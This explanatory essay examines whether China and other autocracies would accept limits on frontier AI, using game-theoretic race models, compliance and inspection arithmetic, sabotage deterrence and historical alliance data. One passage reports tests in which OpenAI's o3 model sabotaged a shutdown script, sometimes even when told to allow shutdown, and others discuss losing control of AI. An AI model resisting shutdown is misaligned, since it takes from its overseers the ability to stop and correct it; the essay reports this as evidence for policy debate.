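# Whether authoritarian states would accept limits on AI, and how that question shapes policy in democracies

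## The claim that authoritarian states would refuse limits on AI

Governments, researchers and companies have proposed many limits on artificial intelligence (AI), ranging from a duty to report accidents to a complete halt to training stronger systems. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A common objection is that authoritarian states would refuse such limits, so a democracy that accepted them would only fall behind. An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. People who raise the objection usually have China in mind first, and often add Russia, Iran and India.

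The objection is that authoritarian states would refuse both restraint, meaning limits on their own AI development or use, and transparency, meaning letting outsiders see what AI systems, computing centres or military uses they have. On this reasoning, democracies should neither slow their own AI development nor reveal more about it.

This reasoning has reached the top levels of the US government. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown on safety grounds. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks said on Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could check a Chinese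 promise anyway. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said.

### The chain of premises

The claim has five steps: rival states want AI for power, they will not sign limits that bind them, they will cheat if they do sign, nobody will be able to detect the cheating, and restraint by democracies therefore only gives those states the lead.

The fullest recent statement of this claim is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), which argues for every step. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. They first published the article in July 2026, two months before the September dispute.

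They argue that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for its economy and for war, and that American and Chinese aims for the world order are fundamentally at odds. They take from the strategist Colin Gray the idea that technology races are about politics, which means that an agreement about the technology does not resolve the political conflict. They conclude that states will undermine any framework that restricts their ability to improve their relative standing. This claim is about states in general, so if it is correct, it also applies to democracies.

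Sacks says that China refuses to sign agreements limiting AI, but Dodge and Hochberg say that it has a "strong preference" for AI arms control. They give two reasons: China's leaders intend to cheat, and those leaders know that China is behind in models and in the hardware to run them. Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty that slowed everyone else while China sped up would be a net gain for China. They see its 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules and to obtain technology from the leading country while regulation delays that country's own work.

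Sacks's claim predicts that China will stay away from serious talks, while Dodge and Hochberg's predicts that it will press for them. A Chinese signature on a binding limit would therefore be strong evidence against Sacks but no evidence against Dodge and Hochberg, who expect it. When they put the chance of a treaty that limits cutting-edge work in the autocracies at "essentially zero", they mean a treaty that changes what those states do. Only a record of what states do after signing could test that claim.

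The part of Dodge and Hochberg's argument that depends on regime type is their case for expecting cheating. They argue that companies in the United States and allied countries more or less obey a treaty because the rule of law backs it, while China's ruling Communist Party can ensure that no company there does. As precedents they cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control, and China under trade agreements, where they accuse it of taking the benefits and blocking enforcement. They also cite Anthropic's report in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, only months after China's premier had offered a plan for global AI governance. The episode is fair evidence of how the Chinese state uses AI, but weaker evidence of treaty-breaking, since Dodge and Hochberg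 name no AI agreement that the campaign violated.

The fourth step concerns verification, or how one state checks that another is keeping its word. Proponents point out that an arms inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email campaign or help to design a protein without any change that an inspector could count. The inputs that matter are compute (the computing power, chiefly specialised chips, used to train and run models), model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run and alter the model), engineers and electricity. Proponents hold that inspectors could not check any of these and that no treaty could cap them. As evidence that even hardware gets past controls, they cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review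 of more than fifty Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

The argument about inspection is the thinnest part of the article. Its key paragraph cites no technical work and falls in a middle section that, according to the article's disclosure, was largely written by Anthropic's model Claude 4.7 and then edited by the authors. The argument is also in some tension with the article's support for strict export controls on the same chips. The article holds that such chokepoints could last for up to ten years under good policy, which assumes that somebody can track where the chips go. A possible reply is that export controls operate at factories and borders in allied hands, while an inspector would need to get inside a Chinese data centre. That difference is real, but it means the obstacle is access more than anything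 peculiar to AI.

They conclude that the United States should move "as quickly as possible" and deny the technology to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea without waiting for anyone's consent. This conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that losing the lead is more dangerous than moving fast. They accept that the technology carries risks, and cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI models. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, and it did so in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Their answer to such risks is to keep the best models out of adversaries' hands, which does not address the danger of a model that its own developer cannot control.

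### What being behind implies

Dodge and Hochberg's second reason is that China wants a treaty because it trails in AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also starts from China's lag, but expects China to reject any agreement on the pace of AI that would leave it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

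The two forecasts differ over whether China would keep the bargain. A slowdown that both countries observed would keep China behind the United States, so a Chinese government that expected to be held to its word would have reason to refuse. If it expected to get away with cheating, it would have reason to sign, because it could catch up while the United States slowed down. Chinese state media denounced Amodei's proposal as a ploy to delay China, whose computing power was by then an estimated one-seventh of America's, Hindustan Times reported. This mirrors the American claim that China would use a safety agreement to win.

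Nothing in this reasoning requires the trailing state to be an autocracy. A democracy in second place would face the same choice.

### Signing, complying and letting others check

Arguments about refusal tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether a state would sign an agreement, whether it would follow the rules, and whether it would let others check.

Whether a government would sign a limit, comply with it and admit inspectors are separate questions. A government can sign and cheat, as Dodge and Hochberg expect. It can also keep to a limit it never signed because its leaders want the limit for domestic reasons, or comply but refuse inspectors because it fears what else they would see in a military computing centre. Evidence on one question is therefore of little help with the others. A vote at the United Nations shows what a government is willing to support publicly, and a chip-counting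 device that works in a laboratory does not show that any government would allow its use.

How much each question matters depends on how much one state relies on trusting the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She therefore favors designing a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which could work between states that distrust each other. Sacks starts from the same distrust but concludes that there should be no pact. They disagree about whether each state can check the other's compliance.

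Checking compliance is not always enough. In Dodge and Hochberg's own account of the Treaty of Versailles, the other parties knew of Germany's violations but lacked the political will to act. The example supports a worry about enforcement, but not the premise that cheating would stay hidden.

### A ladder of restraint

"Limits on AI" can mean anything from a hotline between governments to a global ban, and a state might accept one but refuse the other. The main proposals can be ranked by how much they demand of states.

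1. Incident notices. One state warns another when an AI system has caused, or might cause, serious harm. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's term for advanced AI.) In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two were setting up a direct channel for such warnings; his remarks appear both in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state agency, and in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

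2. Published safety tests. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release and make the results public. Bessent said that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for such testing, which is a good deal less than publishing results.

3. Limits on military use. When Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the two agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

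4. Caps on training. States agree on a ceiling for the compute that goes into a model, or on a pace for new ones. Amodei has spoken of a "speed limit" on AI progress, to be worked out with China over the longer term, and has said that it would probably be very difficult.

5. A halt. States stop frontier development altogether, at least for a time. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

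The argument is strongest for the most demanding limits. A cap on training directly affects who leads in AI, so each side has a strong motive to cheat and a strong need to check on the other. A warning channel slows nobody down, and a state that fails to use it gains little beyond hiding an embarrassment. The Shenzhen understanding falls between these cases. It was easy to announce, but it is hard to see how an outsider would learn whether a commander had made a decision or had only approved a machine's. Dodge and Hochberg also dismiss less demanding limits, calling multilateral AI governance "a diversion at best", but their strategic argument is about limits on cutting-edge work.

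Leaders of democracies can also be reluctant to accept limits on AI. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported.

### Four differently placed states

China is the only one of the four states whose companies develop models near the frontier, so it is the one that would have to agree to a cap or a halt. Russia, Iran and India matter mainly because they vote on international rules, buy chips and models made elsewhere, and use AI militarily. They can also strengthen one camp. Russia, for instance, is among the 29 founding members of the AI organisation that China launched in July 2026, Associated Press reported. If Iran refused to cap the training of frontier models, little would change for now, but a refusal to limit AI in weapons could matter a great deal to its neighbours.

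The four also differ in how they are governed. The best-known classification comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts states into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but with too little fairness or freedom of expression and association to count as a democracy. An electoral democracy meets those standards, and a liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

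| State | V-Dem type for 2025 | Main importance for limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | Develops near-frontier models |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | Voter, buyer and military user |
| Iran | Electoral autocracy, possibly closed | Voter, buyer and military user |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Voter, buyer and military user |
| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Develops frontier models |

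India is the contested entry in the table. Its government holds office through multiparty elections, and Dodge and Hochberg leave India off their list of adversaries. V-Dem's researchers nevertheless moved it from democracy to electoral autocracy in 2020. Two of them explained in the Carter Center's *What Democratic Backsliding Means for India* (2023) that the quality of its elections or the conditions around them fell short. For 2025, India scored 0.38 on V-Dem's electoral index, which runs from 0 to 1, and ranked 106th of 179 countries, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). Other raters are less severe. Freedom House rates India "partly free" and the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a "flawed democracy", according to Kalia's *On global indices measuring democracy* (2024).

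The Indian government rejects such verdicts. Scroll.in's *Foreign minister rejects reports questioning democracy in India* quotes the minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissing the people behind them as "self-appointed custodians of the world". Independent critics have more specific complaints. Open's *A Flawed Measure of Democracy* objects that El Salvador, Honduras and Sierra Leone were rated better electoral democracies than India. Babones, in *Inside the V-Dem Rankings*, considers the index the best documented of its kind, but notes that one component, based on a reading of constitutions, gave Belarus a perfect score for having elected officials.

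V-Dem's own researchers disagree more about its categories than about its data. In a commentary printed with the report, four of the project's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary, because the underlying scores form a continuous scale. Still, Nord and colleagues mark the countries whose scores are close enough to a boundary to make the label uncertain, and India is not among them. Anyone who considers India a democracy has to dispute either the scores or where V-Dem draws the line.

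Whether India counts as a democracy matters for testing the claim. If it does, and it resists limits on AI much as Russia does, something other than regime type must explain at least part of the resistance. US conduct raises the same problem for the claim, and no rater in this dispute classifies the United States as an autocracy.

### The opposing view

The main alternative to the claim also starts from how authoritarian governments stay in power. On this view, rulers who depend on controlling information and organisation have their own reasons to restrain a technology they might lose control of. The head of China's Ministry of State Security warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security, Associated Press reported. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of public AI services, as *Why China's answer to frontier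 AI risk looks different from America's* explains in The Indian Express. A government with such motives might restrain its own developers whether or not it had signed an international agreement, and still refuse foreign inspections.

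## What models of rivalry say about when restraint holds

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Scholars of arms races use it to work out when two rivals would both hold back, given what each side wants and how much it can see of the other. Their models can show what would have to be true for a state to refuse a limit or cheat on one, and whether autocratic government has to be part of the explanation, but they can't show what China's leaders want.

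### Two games that differ in one belief

Suppose two states can each hold back on frontier AI or race for it. The payoffs here are invented, and higher numbers are better. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it takes a lead worth 10 and leaves its rival with 2. If both race, they spend heavily for an uncertain lead and get 4 each.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
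| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| **Race** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (10 instead of 6) or races (4 instead of 2). Both therefore race and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back.

The table leaves out the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster for everybody, for example because the winner loses control of it. Suppose both states put that chance at one half whenever either of them races, and value a disaster at 0. Every payoff that involves racing then falls by half.

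| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A state now does better to hold back if its rival does too (6 instead of 5), but it still does better to race if its rival races (2 instead of 1).

With these payoffs, a lead is worth less than joint restraint once the perceived danger passes 40%. At exactly 40%, a lead worth 10 has a 60% chance of going well, so its expected value is 6, the same as joint restraint. Above that point, whether a state should hold back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. When the danger is 50%, that likelihood must be at least 50%. When the danger is 80%, about 9% is enough.

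Restraint holds only if both sides see the danger. If Chinese leaders thought the danger was slight, they would race whatever the Americans did, and the best American reply would be to race as well, however frightened the Americans were. The same is true with the countries swapped.

In a stag hunt, expecting a rival to refuse limits can also cause it to refuse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise this worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a race exposes the United States to being overtaken, to war and to a loss of human control over AI. They think China is not obviously racing towards AI far beyond human abilities, but might feel compelled to if the belief in a race takes hold. Their evidence is mostly China's public statements and behaviour, so it would not reveal a secret programme.

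Fear of losing control may still be too weak to produce restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. This fits the tables above, where a state that put the danger at 30% would still race.

### Races in which safety costs speed

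Real developers also choose how careful to be, which the tables leave out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

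Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high value of the parameter μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In one case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. With n teams, it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

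If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble and the strong ones can afford more care. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is: with a lead of Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
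|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a gamble is justified. Making every team's capability public is more dangerous than keeping it secret in the second row, but safer in the third, where the teams are less hostile. When all capabilities are public, increasing the number of teams from two to five also raises the risk in the top row from 67% to 83%.

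This complicates the case for transparency. If two bitter rivals revealed that they were nearly level in AI development, both might drop precautions to get ahead. The model doesn't cover transparency about whether a state is keeping to an agreed limit, because its teams have no agreement to keep. It also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck in research.

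Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include luck in their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states face the same choice between safety and speed, but the state with the lower score can still win. A parameter, m, measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is near zero, the outcome is almost all luck, and as m grows, the state that is slightly ahead becomes nearly certain to win.

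More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise a state's chance of winning. Whether openness makes a race safer also depends largely on decisiveness. States that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and race harder. In the model's main example, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and secrecy is safer when it is above 6. So whether the United States and China should want to know how good each other's models are depends on how much a few months' lead is worth, which is one of the things people in this debate disagree about most.

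Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up the race. But he offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately believed it was far behind, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Soviet secrecy had made the race worse. South Africa's secret nuclear programme, by contrast, set off no race, because its rivals did not know how far it had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it.

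They derive their main results for two states with the same type of regime and vary regime type only in an extension, so the race to the bottom does not depend on either state being an autocracy.

Other models consider the laggard, the state that is behind, which in AI is usually taken to be China. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side loses something by walking away. Dodge and Hochberg fear roughly this bargain, because they suspect China wants a treaty in order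 to obtain technology. In the model, the leader shares technology in exchange for the laggard's restraint, so the risk to the leader is that the laggard takes the technology and does not comply.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that a state has signed a limit and is thinking of breaking it in secret. If nobody notices, it gains G. If the other side catches it, which happens with probability p, it loses L. Cheating then has an expected gain of (1 − p)G and an expected loss of pL, so the state complies when

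pL ≥ (1 − p)G, which is the same as p ≥ G/(G + L).

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the secret advantage is useful but limited (G = 30) and the penalty for being caught is L = 60, the chance of detection must be at least 30/90, or one third, for restraint to hold. If the advantage is decisive, such as lasting military dominance (G = 600), and the penalty stays the same, the chance of detection must be at least 600/660, or about 0.91. For one third to be enough again, the penalty would have to rise from 60 to 1,200.

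A large training project takes time, so inspectors have repeated chances to detect it. If monitoring had a 5% chance of exposing the project each month, the cumulative chance of exposure would pass one third in the eighth month but would not reach 0.91 until the forty-seventh. A two-year project falls between those points, so it would be worth the risk for the decisive prize but not for the limited one.

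A government also has less to gain from cheating if its own system might cause a disaster. If it gives its rushed secret project an even chance of winning the prize of 600 and an even chance of losing 540 in a disaster, its expected gain is 300 − 270 = 30, and a detection rate of one third is again enough to deter it. An autocrat who believed that AI might escape his control would therefore need far less monitoring than one who did not, and the same is true of a president.

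Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a fuller version of this condition. In their model a state can pay a cost, k, in each period for a chance, λ, of successfully arming itself. If it fails, the other side still detects the attempt with probability τ. If it succeeds, everyone knows. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

On the left, S is the total value the deal saves both sides, and the state would lose its share of that value if it succeeded in arming or got caught trying. On the right, W − V is what the state would gain by becoming armed, compared with what it would get after the deal collapsed. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one.

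The formula limits the size of the penalty. In the model, the worst a cheater can suffer is the end of the deal, so an agreement that creates little value gives its parties little reason to comply. A penalty as large as the 60 in the simple example might require measures outside the agreement, such as sanctions.

### What inspections reveal

States can make cheating easier to detect by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can nearly always prove its compliance by opening itself up enough, so the fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare.

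Their explanation is that inspections reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal must allow enough inspection to expose cheating while keeping the inspected state secure, and sometimes no level of inspection does both. Similarly, an inspector who checks the size of an AI training run might also learn the developer's methods.

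The illustrative numbers can show how this prevents a deal. Suppose exposure harms the inspected state by 50p, because more thorough monitoring reveals more, and the agreement is worth 20 to that state.

| | Limited prize (G = 30) | Decisive prize (G = 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection needed | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Cost of exposure | about 17 | about 45 |
| Value of the agreement | 20 | 20 |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | No |

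The state accepts when the prize is limited, because it gains 20 by giving up secrets worth about 17. With the decisive prize, it would have to give up about 45, so it refuses even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

The first deal is only narrowly worthwhile. If the only penalty for cheating were losing the agreement, L would be 20, the necessary detection rate would rise to 0.6, and the harm from exposure would be 30, which is more than the agreement is worth. The second deal, over a decisive prize, would become worthwhile if inspectors could reduce the harm from exposure from 50p to 20p, which would bring it to about 18. The prospects for such deals therefore depend heavily on whether engineers can build checks that reveal little beyond compliance.

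A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that it intends to cheat. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam Hussein's Iraq obstructed inspections because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the regime. They also find that Britain, a democracy, resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared revealing its military weaknesses.

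### Where regime type could enter

None of these conditions mentions elections or courts, but the type of regime could change the numbers that go into them.

Secrecy is the most obvious way that regime type could affect an agreement. Where journalists, opposition parties and disgruntled employees can speak freely, some cheating comes to light without inspectors. Suppose such leaks had a 20% chance of exposing a violation in a democracy and none in an autocracy. To reach an overall detection rate of one third, inspectors would need a one-in-six chance of finding the violation in the democracy and a one-in-three chance in the autocracy. The loss from revealing secrets to inspectors would be about 8 for the democracy and about 17 for the autocracy. An autocracy may also value each secret more highly, if its rulers fear that foreigners will pass what they find to domestic opponents. On this account,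 autocracies would be harder to bring into an agreement with inspections, which gives some support to the claim that they would refuse limits.

Time horizons could make an authoritarian leader either more or less willing to accept limits on AI. A leader who expects to rule for decades has reason to value an agreement whose benefits come slowly. A leader who fears a coup next year has little reason to value it, as does a president about to leave office.

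Dodge and Hochberg attribute the difference to the penalty for being caught cheating, which they expect the rule of law to impose in a democracy but not in China. Voters may add to that penalty, but they do not always punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival power. Other countries can impose penalties such as sanctions on either kind of state.

Change inside a state may also matter more than whether it is a democracy or an autocracy. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring, while those that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. Both democracies and autocracies go through such upheaval.

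### Deterrence by sabotage

If agreements are so hard to enforce, states might use threats to restrain their rivals instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, any state that made a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project by cyberattack or, if that failed, by striking its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It would not depend on an autocracy's willingness to sign an agreement or keep its word.

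The threat only works if the rival sees the project in time, is willing to attack and succeeds. These chances multiply. If detection had a 90% chance, and willingness and success 50% each, sabotage would stop the project less than a quarter of the time. In the compliance example, even the limited prize called for a detection rate of one third. (These are again illustrative numbers.)

Critics dispute each of these links. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that mutual sabotage probably will not work. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction.

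They do not rule it out, though. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. The threat would then be most credible when the danger was greatest. Deterrence also depends on knowing what the rival is doing, so the secrecy that makes a treaty hard to check would weaken deterrence too.

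### Could a leading democracy promise restraint?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could make a promise that its rivals would believe, whereas most of the debate is about whether China would keep one. The United States would pledge never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if AI gave it the power to do so. This pledge is narrower than a limit on AI development and is meant to keep frightened rivals from attacking first.

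In models of rivalry, restraint faces two obstacles. First, the balance of power would shift. A penalty that looks heavy today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger, and other states might no longer be able to impose it. Second, intentions change, because officials leave office and those who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach.

In the basic model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains overwhelming power and chooses whether to use it.

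Spending money on reassurance fails as a signal of restraint. An aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would spend the same amount, wait and then trample its rival. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word works better, if it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by trampling its rival, though that gain could be enormous.

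Even an adequate penalty can fail if a restrained government might later turn aggressive. Its rival will hold off from attacking only if the chance of that is no greater than c/V, where c is what the rival would lose in a war and V is what it would lose by being trampled. A rival that thought being trampled was ten times as bad as war would attack once that chance passed one in ten.

Democracy makes a president's promise of restraint more credible in some ways and less in others. Congress can restrain a president, and Patell and Guest suggest strengthening its control over the use of force so that breaking the promise would do a president more political damage. But the existing controls have gaps. The president can limit notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress, and can in practice delay telling the wider intelligence committees indefinitely. Patell and Guest also doubt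 that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. And although regular elections do much to keep a government accountable at home, they also mean that a foreign government cannot know who will hold the power when it arrives.

Their more inventive proposals aim for a penalty that the United States could not prevent. The United States could keep a large stock of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. They admit that the threat of losing the chips might not be enough to deter an attack, that an overwhelmingly powerful United States might take them back by force, and that the US government is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

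They are more hopeful about less extreme conditions. Rivals may doubt that AI can deliver such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would want to use it against them. Reassurance is then much easier, because it only needs to keep a rival's fear below the point at which war looks better than waiting. It may not need to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

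## Whether autocracies break agreements more often

Theoretical models can explain why regime type might affect how reliably a state keeps its promises, but only historical evidence can show whether it does. Political scientists have mostly studied military alliances, because states have been writing alliance treaties for two centuries and a war makes it publicly clear whether an ally honors the treaty.

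### The record of military alliances

Early counts suggested that allies joined each other's wars only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many treaties apply only in particular circumstances. A state that has promised to help an ally under attack breaks no promise if it stays out of a war that the ally started. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, used detailed data on what states had promised between 1816 and 1944 and found that they honoured their commitments about 75% of the time.

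Leeds found that nondemocratic states were more likely to violate their treaties. This is the most direct statistical support for the claim that autocracies would not keep to limits on AI. But major powers were also more likely to violate theirs, and Leeds argues that both groups lose less by breaking an agreement. China belongs to both groups, and the United States is also a major power.

Violations were also more likely after a state's power or way of making policy changed, and Patell and Guest fear AI could bring such changes.

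A second line of research concerns how long alliances last. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations*, found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, dispute that this shows democracies are more reliable. States write treaties partly to make their promises more believable, so a long-lived treaty may show only that its members had a strong need for a written commitment. However, other governments do seem to trust democracies. Between 1950 and 2001, states with democratic allies tended to spend less on their own armed forces.

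Frequent changes of leader could also make it hard for democracies to keep long-term commitments, as Leeds, Mattes and Vogel note in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. They focus on new leaders who draw their support from different domestic interests than their predecessors did, since a leader with the same backers has less reason to change course. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, after the presidency changed parties. Counts of violations can miss such withdrawals, because a government that uses a treaty's exit clause breaks no rule, even though its partners lose the agreement.

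### Who can punish a leader

Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, argues that leaders' ability to commit themselves depends on domestic political institutions. The best-known version of this idea concerns audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public commitment and then abandoning it. If voters would punish a president for backing down, foreign governments have more reason to believe the president.

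Senior officials in a ruling party can punish a leader, as voters can, if they are able to plot without being caught and expect to keep their own posts afterwards. Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964 after getting help from the secret police, which he did not control, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs. A ruler who personally controls the security services and decides who gets high office is much safer. Political scientists call that kind of government a personalist regime.

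Records of military disputes between 1946 and 1999 fit this account. They show how often a state that faced a threat or an attack responded with military action of its own. If the state believed that its challenger would not back down, it should have been less willing to resist. These are the estimated chances of resistance, after allowing for differences such as military power and geography:

| Challenger | Chance that the target resisted |
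|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party state | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

On this measure, a single-party state was as believable as a democracy. Only personalist regimes and autocracies in political upheaval differed from established democracies by a statistically significant margin.

The results have two weaknesses as a guide to AI agreements. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) argue that democracies rarely have disputes over territory, which are the most likely to escalate, and can therefore choose their confrontations more carefully. Tests that ignore this are likely to be biased. The results are also about threats, while an arms limit is a promise of restraint. Leaders back down from threats in public but would try to break an AI agreement in secret.

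Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez came closer to the question in 2014 by studying cooperation between states, and found single-party regimes more cooperative than personalist ones. In later work on conflict, Perry's *Credible Autocracies* (2021) found that party-dominated regimes come into conflict with each other about as often as democracies do. That makes them look less reckless than one might expect of autocracies, but a state can avoid wars and still break its treaties.

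### Personal rule and the bomb

The closest parallel to frontier AI in this literature is the decision to build nuclear weapons. For years, studies repeatedly found that whether a state was a democracy made little difference to that decision. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that those studies grouped very different autocracies together.

A personalist ruler has unusual reasons to want nuclear weapons. He fears foreign intervention, but he also fears that a strong army would overthrow him. A nuclear programme protects him from intervention while leaving the new military power with scientists instead of generals. Few people at home could stop him from spending heavily on it or accepting sanctions.

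The 2012 draft of the article tests this using data from 1946 to 2009. For most of that period, it measures personalism with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether the politburo merely approves his decisions. Because historians disagree about when some weapons programmes began, Way and Weeks run every test on two lists of dates. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years, compared with 2.7% for all other regimes. On the other, the figures were 7% and 2.1%.

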